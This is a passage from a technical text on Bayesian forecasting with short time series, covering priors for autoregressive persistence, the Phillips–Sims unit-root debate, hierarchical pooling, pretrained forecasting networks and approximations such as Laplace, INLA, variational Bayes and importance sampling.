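Almost any reasonable prior leads to the same forecast when a series has a thousand observations, but the choice of prior may change the forecast when there are only forty. In the Spanish growth example, switching from one default prior to another moved the upper ten-year limit by almost two percentage points. An analyst with a short series should therefore choose the prior as carefully as the model and know what each option implies about the future.

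### Default priors for persistence

In an AR(1), the prior for $\phi$ usually matters most at long horizons, because $\phi$ determines how long shocks last. A uniform prior gives every value of $\phi$ the same density, but whether that is neutral depends on the scale. The half-life of a shock, $\log 0.5/\log\phi$, is one year when $\phi$ is 0.5, 6.6 years when it is 0.9 and 69 years when it is 0.99. A uniform prior gives the range from 0.49 to 0.50 the same probability as the range from 0.98 to 0.99, although half-lives differ by about ten days across the lower range and by 35 years across the upper one. An analyst who put a uniform prior on the half-life instead would get a different forecast.

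Jeffreys's rule, from 1946, removes this dependence on scale. It makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood should peak around the true value. For an AR(1) with a known mean of zero and a given first value $y_0$, the information about $\phi$ is

$$
I(\phi)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}E\big[y_t^2\big].
$$

This sum is larger for persistent series because they wander further from their mean, so Jeffreys's rule puts more weight on high persistence. *Approximate Bayes factors for unit root testing* (2021) notes that the resulting prior depends on the starting value, and that the information grows geometrically with the length of the series when $\phi$ is above 1.

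A reference prior maximizes the expected divergence between prior and posterior, so that the data have as much influence as possible. *Penalised complexity priors for stationary autoregressive processes* (Sørbye and Rue, 2016) gives its density for the coefficient $\phi$ of a stationary AR(1) as $1/(\pi\sqrt{1-\phi^2})$. This prior puts 14% of the probability above 0.9, compared with 5% for a uniform prior between −1 and 1.

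The table compares the densities for forty observations after a starting value of zero, with the density at $\phi=0.5$ set to 1.

| φ | Uniform | Reference | Jeffreys, given the first value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| 1.05 | 1 | 0 | 9.1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

With $\phi=1.1$, a departure from the mean grows 45-fold in forty years. Few analysts would consider that thirty times as plausible as $\phi=0.5$.

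### The dispute between Phillips and Sims

Econometricians argued about these priors around 1990 because they wanted to know whether series such as GDP have a unit root. Forecasts depend on the answer, because their intervals keep widening with the horizon if $\phi$ is 1 but level off if $\phi$ is 0.9.

Christopher Sims and Harald Uhlig (1991) used a uniform prior in *Understanding Unit Rooters* and showed that the likelihood and the posterior can both be symmetric around the least-squares estimate, even near a unit root, where the estimate is biased and its sampling distribution is skewed. On this view, bias describes what would happen in samples that never occurred, so an analyst with one sample has no reason to correct for it.

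Peter Phillips replied that the uniform prior was not neutral, because it gives too much weight to stationary values. In *To Criticize the Critics*, he replaced it with the Jeffreys prior (last column of the table), and the evidence against unit roots became much weaker. Stock (1991), in *Bayesian Approaches to the 'Unit Root' Problem*, showed that intervals based on the uniform prior can have very poor coverage. When he simulated series of 100 observations with a true unit root and fitted an AR(1) with a trend, nominal 95% intervals for $\phi$ contained the true value only 39% of the time.

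Phillips's prior has the opposite fault. Stock cites simulations by Kim and Maddala with a true $\phi$ of 0.5. Phillips's prior gave estimates much too close to 1, while the uniform prior caused little bias. Critics also thought Phillips's prior put unrealistic weight on explosive values. *Cointegration and unit root tests* (2020) calls that objection "nonsensical", because Jeffreys's rule guarantees the same inferences on every scale. But a forecaster needs a prior that implies plausible futures, and consistency across scales does not make an explosive economy more plausible.

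In *Comment on 'To Criticize the Critics,' by Peter C. B. Phillips*, Sims appealed to the likelihood principle, which holds that data sets with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions about the parameters. Phillips's prior fits poorly with that principle because it changes with the planned number of observations. In *On Bayesian Routes to Unit Roots*, Schotman and Van Dijk (1991) considered both priors ill suited to testing whether $\phi$ is exactly 1, since neither integrates to one. Phillips answered eight discussants in *Bayesian Routes and Unit Roots* and again called for objective priors.

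Much of the disagreement depended on how the first observation was treated. Jarociński and Marcet (2014), in *Contrasting Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches to Autoregressions*, point out that frequentist simulations usually draw it from the long-run distribution of the process, while the standard Bayesian formulas take it as given. Taking it as given amounts to assuming that the series could have started almost any distance from its mean.

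They simulated series of 100 observations with an unknown constant under each assumption. When the first observation came from the long-run distribution, an estimate of 0.95 for $\phi$ implied a true value of about 0.97 under a uniform prior, so the Bayesian adjusted the estimate upwards just as a frequentist would. When the first observation's standard deviation was 100 times larger, neither had a reason to adjust. A series that starts far from its mean takes a long time to return, and the speed of that return shows $\phi$ clearly.

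The adjustment arises because the long-run distribution adds a term to the sum of squares in the likelihood:

$$
\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-c-\phi y_{t-1})^2 \;+\; \frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}\,(y_0-c-\phi y_0)^2 .
$$

Apart from the factor in front, the last term is what an extra observation would contribute if the series had equalled $y_0$ in two consecutive years. A random walk ($c=0$, $\phi=1$) fits such an observation perfectly for any $y_0$, so including the term moves the estimate of $\phi$ towards 1.

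An analyst can therefore correct part of the downward bias in $\hat\phi$ by including the first observation in the likelihood, without an unusual prior. This makes sense for annual growth, since the economy existed long before the records began, but not for a product whose sales started at launch. Jarociński and Marcet add that many studies of vector autoregressions, which model several series jointly, find that more persistence improves forecasts.

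The two approaches still disagree if the analyst knows the constant. *Confidence distributions for the autoregressive parameter* (2023), which derives priors from frequentist confidence statements, finds that in large samples a flat prior suits a stationary series, while a true unit root requires a spike of probability at a parameter value of exactly 1. An analyst who considers a unit root plausible should assign it a separate probability and average the forecasts from the stationary and unit-root cases.

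### Weakly informative priors

Default priors do not use what the analyst knows about the subject. A weakly informative prior uses just enough of that knowledge to make absurd values unlikely, without determining what can be estimated from the data.

Sørbye and Rue build such priors from a simple base model. They measure how far the full model departs from the base model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and give this distance an exponential distribution. The analyst then sets the rate with one probability statement. If the base model is white noise ($\phi=0$), the prior satisfies

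$$
P(|\phi|>U)=\exp\!\big(-\theta\sqrt{-\ln(1-U^2)}\big).
$$

An analyst who thinks there is a 10% chance that $|\phi|$ exceeds 0.9 gets $\theta\approx1.8$. Half the probability then lies between −0.37 and 0.37.

The base model can also be a series that never changes ($\phi=1$). If the analyst then wants a 75% chance that $\phi$ exceeds 0.5, the formula for this case implies a 44% chance that it exceeds 0.9. An analyst who meant only that growth is probably persistent may not have intended that, and would not notice without calculating it.

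For a standard deviation, the same approach gives an exponential prior with rate $-\ln(\alpha)/U$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the standard deviation exceeds $U$. This prior helps with the zero estimates of drift that occur in local level models. In the spare part example, sales have noise with a standard deviation of 6 units, and the true drift in the level is 1 unit a week. Setting a 5% chance that the drift exceeds 3 units gives a rate of 1. Suppose the likelihood for a drift of $x$ peaks at zero and falls off as $e^{-x^2/2}$. Maximum likelihood then gives a forecast standard deviation of 6 half a year ahead, when the true figure is 7.9. The posterior average of $x^2$ is 0.47, which raises the forecast standard deviation to about 7.0, closing half of the gap. The analyst has to average over the posterior because it still peaks at zero, and using only the peak would give the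 same forecast as maximum likelihood.

An inverse-gamma prior for the variance keeps even the posterior's peak above zero, because the prior's density is zero there. However, it can rule out small variances almost completely. With a shape parameter of 2.5, the probability that the variance is below a tenth of its prior mean is about 1 in 70,000, compared with 36% under an exponential prior on the standard deviation. If the level may not be drifting at all, the inverse-gamma prior can make the forecast intervals much too wide.

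### Restricting the model to stationary values

An analyst who is sure that a series returns to its mean can limit $\phi$ to values between −1 and 1. This removes the explosive draws that gave some predictive distributions an infinite variance. In longer autoregressions, the coefficients that make the process stationary form a complicated region. Sørbye and Rue therefore put their priors on the partial autocorrelations, each of which measures the correlation between values $k$ steps apart after removing the effect of the values in between. The process is stationary exactly when every partial autocorrelation lies between −1 and 1. For an AR(2), they are $r_1=\phi_1/(1-\phi_2)$ and $r_2=\phi_2$. The persistent model with coefficients 1.4 and −0.45 has $r_1=0.97$, close to the boundary at 1.

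Under a uniform prior, restricting the coefficient to stationary values adds to the downward bias in short series. Suppose thirty observations give an estimate of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.08, and treat the likelihood as a normal curve. About 11% of the posterior draws exceed 1, and discarding them lowers the posterior mean to 0.88. The reference prior, which is also limited to stationary values, gives a posterior mean of 0.91. The forecast standard deviation ten steps ahead is 10% larger at 0.91 than at 0.88.

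### Checking a prior by simulation

Priors that look reasonable one at a time can produce absurd series together. A shock standard deviation of 4 points is possible for growth rates, and so perhaps is $\phi=0.99$, but in combination they give growth a long-run standard deviation of 28 points. Simulation reveals such problems before the data enter the calculation:

1. Choose priors that integrate to one, so that it is possible to draw from them.
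2. Before running anything, write down what would count as absurd, such as average growth above 10% over forty years.
3. Draw a set of parameters from the prior, simulate a series as long as the real one plus the forecast period, and repeat this a thousand times.
4. Discard or tighten any prior that often produces absurd series.
5. Fit the model under the chosen prior and two or three alternatives that also pass, and report how far the forecast limits move.

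A normal prior for average growth with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 fails at step 4. It implies a one-in-three chance that the economy grows or shrinks by more than 10% a year on average, and at 10% annual growth GDP would reach 45 times its starting size in forty years. Martin and colleagues also stress checking that the prior does not conflict with the observed data. If the real series looks unlike anything the prior generates, the analyst should find out why before forecasting.

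The change reported at step 5 is easy to calculate for a mean. Let $\bar y$ be the estimated mean and $v$ its sampling variance, and let the prior for the true mean $\theta$ be normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$. The posterior is proportional to

$$
\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\bar y-\theta)^2}{2v}-\frac{(\theta-m)^2}{2\tau^2}\right).
$$

Completing the square in $\theta$ gives a normal distribution with mean

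$$
w\,\bar y+(1-w)\,m,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v}.
$$

For the forty growth rates, $\bar y$ is 2.5 and $v$ is about 0.40. A prior centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the data 91% of the weight and hardly moves the estimate. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, the data get 38% of the weight and the estimate falls to 2.2, which lowers both limits of the tenth-year forecast by about 0.3 points. Reporting both results shows readers how much the forecast depends on the prior.

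### Can a bad prior do worse than a plug-in?

It can. Martin and colleagues quote a remark by Clive Granger from 1986 that a good Bayesian will forecast better than a non-Bayesian, "who will do better than a bad Bayesian". The normal case shows how bad the prior has to be. If the true mean lies a distance $\delta$ from the prior mean, the posterior mean has an expected squared error of $w^2v+(1-w)^2\delta^2$, compared with $v$ for the sample mean. The prior therefore improves the estimate whenever

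$$
\delta^2 < 2\tau^2+v .
$$

A prior can do harm only if the truth is more than about 1.4 prior standard deviations from the prior mean, and the size of the harm depends on how narrow the prior is. Suppose true average growth is 5% and the prior mean is 2%. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the expected squared error is almost nine times that of the sample mean. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it is only about 1% higher. Wide priors and the simulation check thus protect against the worst cases, whereas a plug-in forecast has no such protection when the likelihood is misleading, for instance when it peaks at zero drift.

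Stock raises a different objection, that readers with other priors cannot use the result. He contrasts a politician who commissions a poll with a newspaper that publishes one. The politician has a decision to make and can sensibly combine the poll with earlier beliefs. The newspaper wants its published ranges to be right 95% of the time over the years, so it should report a confidence interval. A shop that sets its own inventory is in the politician's position, but a statistical office is closer to the newspaper's. Showing results under several priors helps the office's readers, though it does not guarantee coverage. Stock also asks why an analyst who chooses priors for their frequentist properties does not use frequentist methods instead. For forecasts, the answer depends partly on which method is easier to compute and which has better coverage in simulations.

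### Learning the prior from related series

If an analyst has many related series, the spread of their parameters shows what the prior should be. A hierarchical model treats the mean of each series as a draw from a common normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and estimates $m$ and $\tau^2$ along with everything else. For $n$ independent observations with variance $\sigma^2$, the sampling variance $v$ is $\sigma^2/n$, and the weight on the series' own average becomes

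$$
w=\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2/\tau^2}.
$$

The other series carry as much weight as $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ extra observations. Suppose annual growth in each region of a country varies around the region's own mean with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 4$ points, and the regional means vary with a standard deviation of $\tau = 1$ point. The other regions then carry as much weight as 16 extra years of data. The table shows the result for a region that has averaged 5% growth when the average over all regions is 2%.

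| Years of data | Weight on own average | Estimated mean | Standard error alone | Standard error with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33% | 3.0% | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 65% | 4.0% | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 86% | 4.6% | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Pooling hardly narrows the forecast for a single year, because most of the uncertainty comes from that year's shock, which has a standard deviation of 4 points. With thirty years of data, pooling reduces the forecast standard deviation only from 4.07 to 4.04. It has a larger effect on the centre of the forecast, which moves from 5% to 4%.

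The regional averages should have variance $\tau^2+\sigma^2/n$, so the analyst can estimate $\tau^2$ from their observed variance. With thirty years of data, $\sigma^2/n$ is 0.53, so an observed variance of 1.53 gives an estimate of 1. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.5 with twenty regions and about 1.1 with five. With five regions, the estimate may well be zero, which would force every region to have the same mean. This is the earlier zero-variance problem, now in the variance between regions, and the analyst can again address it by putting a prior on $\tau$ and averaging over it. The same approach can pool persistence, seasonal patterns or the demand for slow-moving goods.

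A single long series can also inform a prior. Three months of daily bicycle hire data contain almost no information about the yearly cycle in demand, but an analyst could use the yearly cycle from decades of temperature records as a prior for it. This prior has to be much wider than the standard errors of the temperature model, because the records determine the temperature cycle very precisely but demand may not follow temperature exactly.

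### Clustered local projections

Pooling gives misleading estimates if the series are not alike. Clark and Huber (2026), in *Clustered Local Projections for Short and Ultra-Short Time Series*, address this with a model that sorts the series into groups. They estimate impulse responses, which trace the effect of a shock, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates, over the following months. A local projection estimates the response in each month with a separate regression of that month's outcome on the shock and control variables. Their model pulls each series' estimated response towards its group's average, and each group's average towards the average for the whole panel. It allows up to eight groups and estimates the number from the data.

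Clark and Huber tested the method on simulated panels calibrated to American monthly data. Each panel had 80 series in four groups. Half of the series had 500 months of data, and the others had 100 to 150 months in one version of the experiment and 25 to 60 in another. They ran 500 replications and measured the coverage of nominal 90% intervals for the responses.

| Length in months | Method | 0–4 months ahead | 5–12 months ahead | 13–24 months ahead |
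|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–60 | Separate estimates | 47% | 32% | 25% |
| 25–60 | Pooled within groups | 85% | 79% | 63% |
| 100–150 | Separate estimates | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 100–150 | Pooled within groups | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| 500 | Separate estimates | 89% | 86% | 83% |
| 500 | Pooled within groups | 86% | 83% | 81% |

In the shortest series, each separate regression has 29 coefficients, so Clark and Huber could fit one for only 19% of the combinations of series and horizon that had any data. The figures for separate estimates come only from those cases. Pooling made estimates possible in the rest, but coverage at long horizons was still far below 90%.

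The pooled figures include a correction that Clark and Huber made after fitting the model. Successive outcomes overlap in a local projection, so the errors are correlated over time. The likelihood treats them as independent, and a good prior does not fix this. Without the correction, the Bayesian intervals for series of 100 to 150 months had coverage of only about 45%. In the shortest series, the correction raised coverage from 60% to 85% at short horizons but made almost no difference at long ones.

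How the series are grouped also matters. With 500 months of data, pooling within groups made the estimates 5% to 7% less accurate than separate regressions, while moving all the coefficients towards one common average made them 24% to 60% less accurate. The series within the simulated groups were more alike than those in many real groups, and half of each panel consisted of long series that the model could learn from. These results concern impulse responses, not forecasts, so they do not show how pooling would affect the coverage of prediction intervals. Clark and Huber cite work by Müller and Watson (2025) on pooling for forecasts.

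### Networks trained in advance

A neural network can make even more use of other series. Its developers train it on a huge collection of series to predict the distribution of future values from past ones, and users then apply it to a new series without fitting anything.

The training series can come from a prior. The developer draws parameters from the prior, simulates a series with them, gives the network the early part as input, and scores its forecast of the rest with the logarithmic score. After millions of repetitions, the network approximates the forecast with the best average score. That forecast is the posterior predictive distribution, by the same inequality that proved averaging optimal under this score. Such networks, called prior-data fitted networks, do the slow calculation once, during training, and then produce an approximate Bayesian forecast for any new series almost immediately.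 The approximation can be poor for series unlike those in the training set.

Most large forecasting networks learn from real series as well. Google Research released TimesFM-3, which has 330 million parameters, on 31 August 2026. Its training data contain more than a trillion time points from public datasets, web traffic, search trends and simulations. The collection acts as a prior, but nobody can write it down or simulate from it, so users have to judge it by the network's forecasts.

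Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, did this with simulated data, which the network could not have memorized. They used nine processes, including autoregressions, seasonal models, a sudden break in level, growth that flattens out, and intermittent demand. For each process they generated 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200) and forecast the next 12 values. TimesFM-3 outputs only the 10th to 90th percentiles, so its widest interval has a nominal coverage of 80%.

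TimesFM-3's average coverage over the nine processes was between 80.2% and 83.4% at every length, even with 24 observations, where the classical methods fell short. But for individual combinations of process and length, coverage ranged from 58.3% to 92.1%. The average is close to 80% partly because intervals that are too wide for some processes offset intervals that are too narrow for others, and someone with a single series cannot tell which case applies. Automatic ARIMA, which selects its own terms, had the same problem, and its coverage missed 80% by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for TimesFM-3.

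The study also shows that much of the network's advantage in point forecasts of short series arises because classical methods have to select a model. Ebrahim and colleagues gave an "oracle" ARIMA the true number of terms, so that it only had to estimate the coefficients by maximum likelihood. Its point forecasts beat those of TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 combinations of ARIMA process and length. In three non-seasonal processes with 24 observations, having to choose the terms raised the error of automatic ARIMA by 10% to 14%. The comparison does not show how much wider the oracle's intervals should have been.

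On seasonal data, the ranking reversed as the series got longer. With 24 monthly observations, or two yearly cycles, automatic ARIMA never chose a seasonal model, and TimesFM-3 had a 42% smaller error on data from a seasonal ARIMA process. With four or more cycles, automatic ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% smaller than TimesFM-3's. Repeating the value from the same month of the previous year also beat TimesFM-3 on that process at every length.

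Ebrahim and colleagues then shortened 1,000 real monthly series from the M4 competition to their last 24, 48 or 96 observations. The table shows the average scaled error over the next 18 months (lower is better). TiRex is a smaller pre-trained network, and the combination averages the forecasts of three classical methods.

| Method | 24 observations | 48 observations | 96 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
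| TiRex | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Classical combination | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.18 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

The networks had a clear advantage with two years of data, but with four years they no longer had one over the combination. Some of the advantage may have arisen because their training data could have included M4 series.

The networks had a more serious weakness at longer horizons. On a simulated series of 200 observations that had levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 over the next 48 steps, and two other networks also predicted a decline. An analyst who could simulate from the networks' implicit prior might have caught this absurd forecast in advance. Without that option, users can simulate series from processes that resemble their data, have the network forecast each series, and count how often its intervals contain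 the outcome.

Developers are also trying to make networks estimate their own uncertainty. In *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026) choose among a collection of small pre-trained Bayesian networks by how uncertain each is about the new data. On seven datasets, the coverage of nominal 90% intervals was 89% with this method, compared with 82% when networks were chosen by how similar their training data was to the new data. They did not test this method specifically on short series.

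## Approximating the posterior when no formula exists

An autoregression has an exact posterior because the analyst observes the series directly, the shocks are normal, and the prior times the likelihood gives a known distribution. Few other forecasting models meet all three conditions. Martin and colleagues point out that a posterior has a formula mainly when the likelihood belongs to the exponential family, a class that includes the normal and Poisson distributions, and the analyst pairs it with a matching or conventional vague prior. Otherwise, the analyst can at best compute the prior times the likelihood for any parameter values, and has to approximate the distribution that this product describes.

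### Where the formula breaks down

Hidden states are the most common obstacle. The likelihood of the parameters $\theta$ is then an integral over every path $x_{1:n}$ that the state could have taken:

$$
p(y_{1:n}\mid\theta)=\int p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n},\theta)\,p(x_{1:n}\mid\theta)\,dx_{1:n}.
$$

For thirty weeks of spare-part sales, the integral has thirty dimensions, and a grid with ten points per dimension would need $10^{30}$ evaluations. In the local level model, the Kalman filter avoids the grid by updating a normal distribution for the hidden level after each observation, which also gives the exact likelihood. But that likelihood depends on the two variances in a complicated way, so their posterior still has no standard form.

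When the data are counts, even the likelihood has no exact formula. A slow-moving item might sell 0, 2, 0 and 1 units in consecutive weeks. A natural model gives each week's sales a Poisson distribution with mean $e^{x_t}$ and lets $x_t$ follow an AR(1). The likelihood is then the integral, over the unobserved $x_t$, of a product of Poisson probabilities and normal densities, and this integral has no known formula.

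Restrictions on the parameters are easier to handle. An analyst who limits $\phi$ to stationary values can still draw from the unrestricted posterior and discard the explosive draws. But if the analyst also includes the first observation in the likelihood to reduce the downward bias in $\hat\phi$, the likelihood gains a factor of $\sqrt{1-\phi^2}$ and the posterior for the coefficients is no longer normal.

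When a model has only one or two parameters and a computable likelihood, a grid is enough. For the local level model, the analyst could try 100 values of each variance. Each of the 10,000 combinations takes one pass of the Kalman filter through thirty weeks, so compiled code would run them all in under a second. Every further parameter multiplies the work by 100, which is why Martin and colleagues consider this approach feasible on its own only in very low-dimensional models. The alternatives follow, roughly in order of how much computation they need.

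### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there:

1. Find the parameter values $\hat\theta$ at which the log of the prior times the likelihood is highest.
2. Compute the matrix $H$ of its second derivatives at that point, with the sign reversed.
3. Draw parameters from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$.

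The normal approximation to the posterior becomes exact in large samples under standard conditions, because the posterior approaches a normal distribution. In short series, the approximation can depend heavily on the scale the analyst chooses for the parameters.

Thirty independent normal observations show this clearly, because the exact answer is known. After averaging over the unknown mean, 29 degrees of freedom remain. Let $v=\sigma^2/s^2$ be the true variance divided by its usual estimate, and take a prior that is flat in $\log\sigma$. In terms of $\lambda=\log v$, the log posterior is

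$$
\log p(\lambda\mid y)=\text{constant}-\tfrac{29}{2}\left(\lambda+e^{-\lambda}\right).
$$

The log posterior peaks at $\lambda=0$, where its second derivative is $-29/2$. The Laplace approximation is therefore normal with mean 0 and variance 2/29. This gives a 95% range for $v$ of $e^{\pm1.96\times0.263}$, or 0.60 to 1.67.

On the scale of the variance itself, the change of variable adds a factor of $1/v$ to the density:

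$$
\log p(v\mid y)=\text{constant}-\tfrac{31}{2}\log v-\tfrac{29}{2v}.
$$

This peaks at 29/31, or 0.94, and the curvature implies a standard deviation of 0.24. The 95% range is now 0.47 to 1.40, although the data, model and prior are the same.

The table compares these ranges with the exact one. The last column gives half the width of a 95% forecast interval under each posterior, as a multiple of $s$, before adding the small allowance for error in the mean.

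| Method | 95% range for σ²/s² | Exact probability above the range | Forecast multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.63 to 1.81 | 2.5% | 2.05 |
| Laplace, log σ² | 0.60 to 1.67 | 4.3% | 2.01 |
| Laplace, σ² | 0.47 to 1.40 | 13% | 1.91 |

Treating $s$ as the true standard deviation gives a multiplier of 1.96. The Laplace approximation on the raw scale gives a narrower interval, so averaging over a badly approximated posterior can be worse than not averaging. The exact posterior of a variance has a long right tail, and a normal curve fitted on the raw scale misses most of that tail and is centred too low.

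Analysts should therefore transform parameters to make the posterior more symmetric before applying the method. Logarithms suit variances, and $\log[(1+\phi)/(1-\phi)]$ suits a stationary autoregressive coefficient. Both transformations also prevent impossible draws, such as negative variances. In this example, $\sigma^{-2/3}$ works better than the logarithm. On that scale, the Laplace range matches the exact range to two decimal places, because the cube root of a chi-square variable is almost exactly normal.

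Transforming the parameter can also fail. For the spare part's weekly drift $x$, an exponential prior and a likelihood that decreased as the drift rose from zero gave a posterior proportional to $e^{-x-x^2/2}$. This posterior peaks at the boundary, zero drift, where its slope is not zero, so the Laplace approximation does not apply. On the log scale it has a proper peak at 0.62 units a week, but the upper end of the Laplace range is 3.3 units, twice the exact value of 1.65. For a single awkward parameter, a grid works better.

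Researchers have also tried to correct the Laplace approximation's symmetry directly. *Laplace and skew-Laplace approximations for Dirichlet process mixture posterior density* (2026) notes that the theory behind the approximation mainly concerns large samples, and that real posteriors are often skewed or heavy-tailed. It uses a correction developed by Pozza and colleagues. In effect, the analyst compares the posterior density at each draw with the density at its mirror image across the peak, then keeps the draw or moves it to the mirror image with probabilities proportional to the two densities. In the example above, this changes the log-scale range from 0.60–1.67 to 0.64–1.76, removing more than half of the error at the upper end.

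The method's main advantage is speed. *Stable and practical semi-Markov modelling of intermittently-observed data* (2025) applied it to simulated records of movements between states. The method took about 1% as long as MCMC and approximated the posterior reasonably well, but it tended to overestimate the logarithms of the shape parameters, with a median error of 0.11. The prior range for these logarithms was −0.7 to 0.6, so the error was noticeable but not severe. It was smaller in a simpler model without shape parameters.

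A peak on a boundary, or a matrix $H$ with an eigenvalue near zero, is a clear sign that the approximation will fail. It also helps to repeat the calculation on another scale. If the forecast limits change appreciably, at least one of the two approximations is poor.

### Integrated nested Laplace approximation

A demand model fitted to fifty weeks of sales has fifty hidden states but perhaps only three parameters. The states often have a nearly normal posterior once the parameters are fixed, while the parameters do not. Integrated nested Laplace approximation (INLA) therefore uses a normal approximation for the states and a grid for the parameters.

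For each grid point $\theta$, the analyst finds the most probable path of states, $\hat x(\theta)$, and fits a normal distribution $\tilde p_G$ around it. The posterior weight of that grid point is approximately

$$
\tilde p(\theta\mid y)\;\propto\;\left.\frac{p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\tilde p_G(x\mid\theta,y)}\right|_{x=\hat x(\theta)} .
$$

By the definition of conditional probability, this ratio would be exact if $\tilde p_G$ were the exact distribution of the states. The analyst then uses these weights to average the state distributions over the grid. The calculation is fast because each state depends directly only on its neighbours, so most entries in the matrices are zero.

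INLA requires the states to have a joint normal prior, which rules out states that switch between regimes, for example. When the observations are normal too, as in the local level model, the distribution of the states is exactly normal and the only error comes from the grid. With counts, the approximation is weakest when most observations are zero. Suppose the logarithm of expected demand has a standard normal prior and the shop sells nothing that week. A normal curve fitted at the peak of the posterior implies expected demand of 0.78 units, but the exact figure is 0.68. INLA software offers corrections for this skewness.

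If grid points at the edge have substantial weight, the grid is too small. An analyst with many similar series can also run MCMC on a few of them and compare the forecast limits.

### Variational Bayes

Variational Bayes turns the approximation into a search. The analyst chooses a family of convenient distributions $q$ and finds the member that maximizes

$$
\text{ELBO}(q)=E_q\big[\log p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]-E_q\big[\log q(\theta)\big].
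$$

ELBO stands for evidence lower bound. The logarithm of the total probability of the data equals the ELBO plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the posterior. Because this sum does not depend on $q$, raising the ELBO reduces the divergence and brings $q$ closer to the posterior. The analyst can do this without knowing the missing constant.

The simplest family treats all parameters as independent, which usually makes $q$ too narrow because the divergence penalizes $q$ far more for putting probability where the posterior has almost none than for leaving out part of the posterior. If two parameters have a joint normal posterior with correlation $r$, the best independent approximation has the right means, but its variances are only $1-r^2$ times the true ones.

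In the growth example, the constant $c$ and the coefficient $\phi$ have a correlation of about −0.73. The independent approximation would cut the standard deviation of $\phi$ from 0.14 to 0.09. After growth of −5%, uncertainty about the two coefficients should widen the one-year interval by 14%, but the approximation would widen it by only 4%. An analyst can avoid this error by measuring growth as a deviation from its sample average, which nearly eliminates the correlation.

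State space models are harder, because $q$ has to describe the states as well. Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and Martin (2022), in *Variational Bayes in State Space Models*, show that a poor approximation for the states can prevent the parameter estimates from converging to the truth, however long the series. Each new observation brings a new state, so the error in approximating the states can grow as fast as the information in the data. They prove this for a simple linear model with a very crude family, whose mean is zero whatever the data, so the proof does not show how large the error is with better families.

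Their simulations compared more realistic methods: MCMC and two variational methods. One variational method approximated only the posterior of the parameters and simulated the states, and the other approximated the posterior of both the parameters and the states. They generated 11,000 observations from each of three processes with a hidden mean and a hidden volatility. The first process had a persistent mean and constant volatility, the second had a constant average level and persistent volatility, and the third had persistence in both.

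The table shows the error in the estimated volatility, measured against the estimate computed with the true parameters. It also shows the average interval score for 10,000 one-step forecasts. This score is the width of the 95% interval plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, so lower is better.

| Measure | Process | MCMC | Variational, parameters only | Variational, parameters and states |
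|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in volatility | 1 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.098 |
| | 2 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.251 |
| | 3 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.223 |
| Interval score | 1 | 4.01 | 4.02 | 4.03 |
| | 2 | 4.09 | 4.10 | 4.32 |
| | 3 | 4.42 | 4.44 | 4.71 |
| Run time (seconds) | all | 66–72 | 67–72 | 121–130 |

Approximating the states roughly doubled the error in the volatility for the first process and made it almost ten times as large for the other two. The forecasts worsened much less. Their interval score was less than 1% worse than MCMC's for the first process and 5% to 6% worse for the others. Frazier and colleagues think this method's posterior probably had tails that were too thin, which made the forecast distribution too narrow.

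The paper concludes that the methods differ little over short evaluation periods, but its results are mixed. For the third process, the weaker method's interval score was 11% worse than MCMC's over the first 100 forecasts, 5% worse over 1,000 and 6% worse over 10,000. The result for 100 forecasts could easily be due to chance, because a few misses have a large effect on the average.

The study's more important limitation for short series is that every forecast used at least 1,000 past observations, so the parameters were already well determined. A method that understates parameter uncertainty could do more harm with fifty observations, but the size of that effect can't be estimated from these simulations. The simulations also give no reason to choose variational Bayes for speed in a model of this size. Variational Bayes is more useful for models with thousands of parameters, such as a hierarchical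 model of an entire product range.

The search can settle on a stable maximum even when the best member of the family approximates the posterior poorly, so convergence does not show that the answer is accurate. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) proposes testing the result with importance sampling.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws parameters from a convenient distribution $g$, known as the proposal, and then corrects for having used the wrong distribution. The proposal can be a Laplace or variational approximation. Each draw $\theta_i$ receives the weight

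$$
w_i=\frac{p(y\mid\theta_i)\,p(\theta_i)}{g(\theta_i)},\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.
$$

Draws get large weights where $g$ puts less probability than the posterior does, and small weights where it puts more. The weighted average of any quantity converges to its posterior average as the number of draws grows.

Convergence can be very slow if the proposal is too narrow. If the proposal is the raw-scale Laplace approximation from the variance example, only about five of 4,000 draws will fall more than three standard deviations above the centre, and they have to represent 4.8% of the exact posterior. A draw three standard deviations out has 11 times the weight of one at the centre, and a draw four standard deviations out has 140 times. With the log-scale approximation, a draw three standard deviations out has only 2.7 times the weight of one at the centre. A t distribution is a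 safer proposal still.

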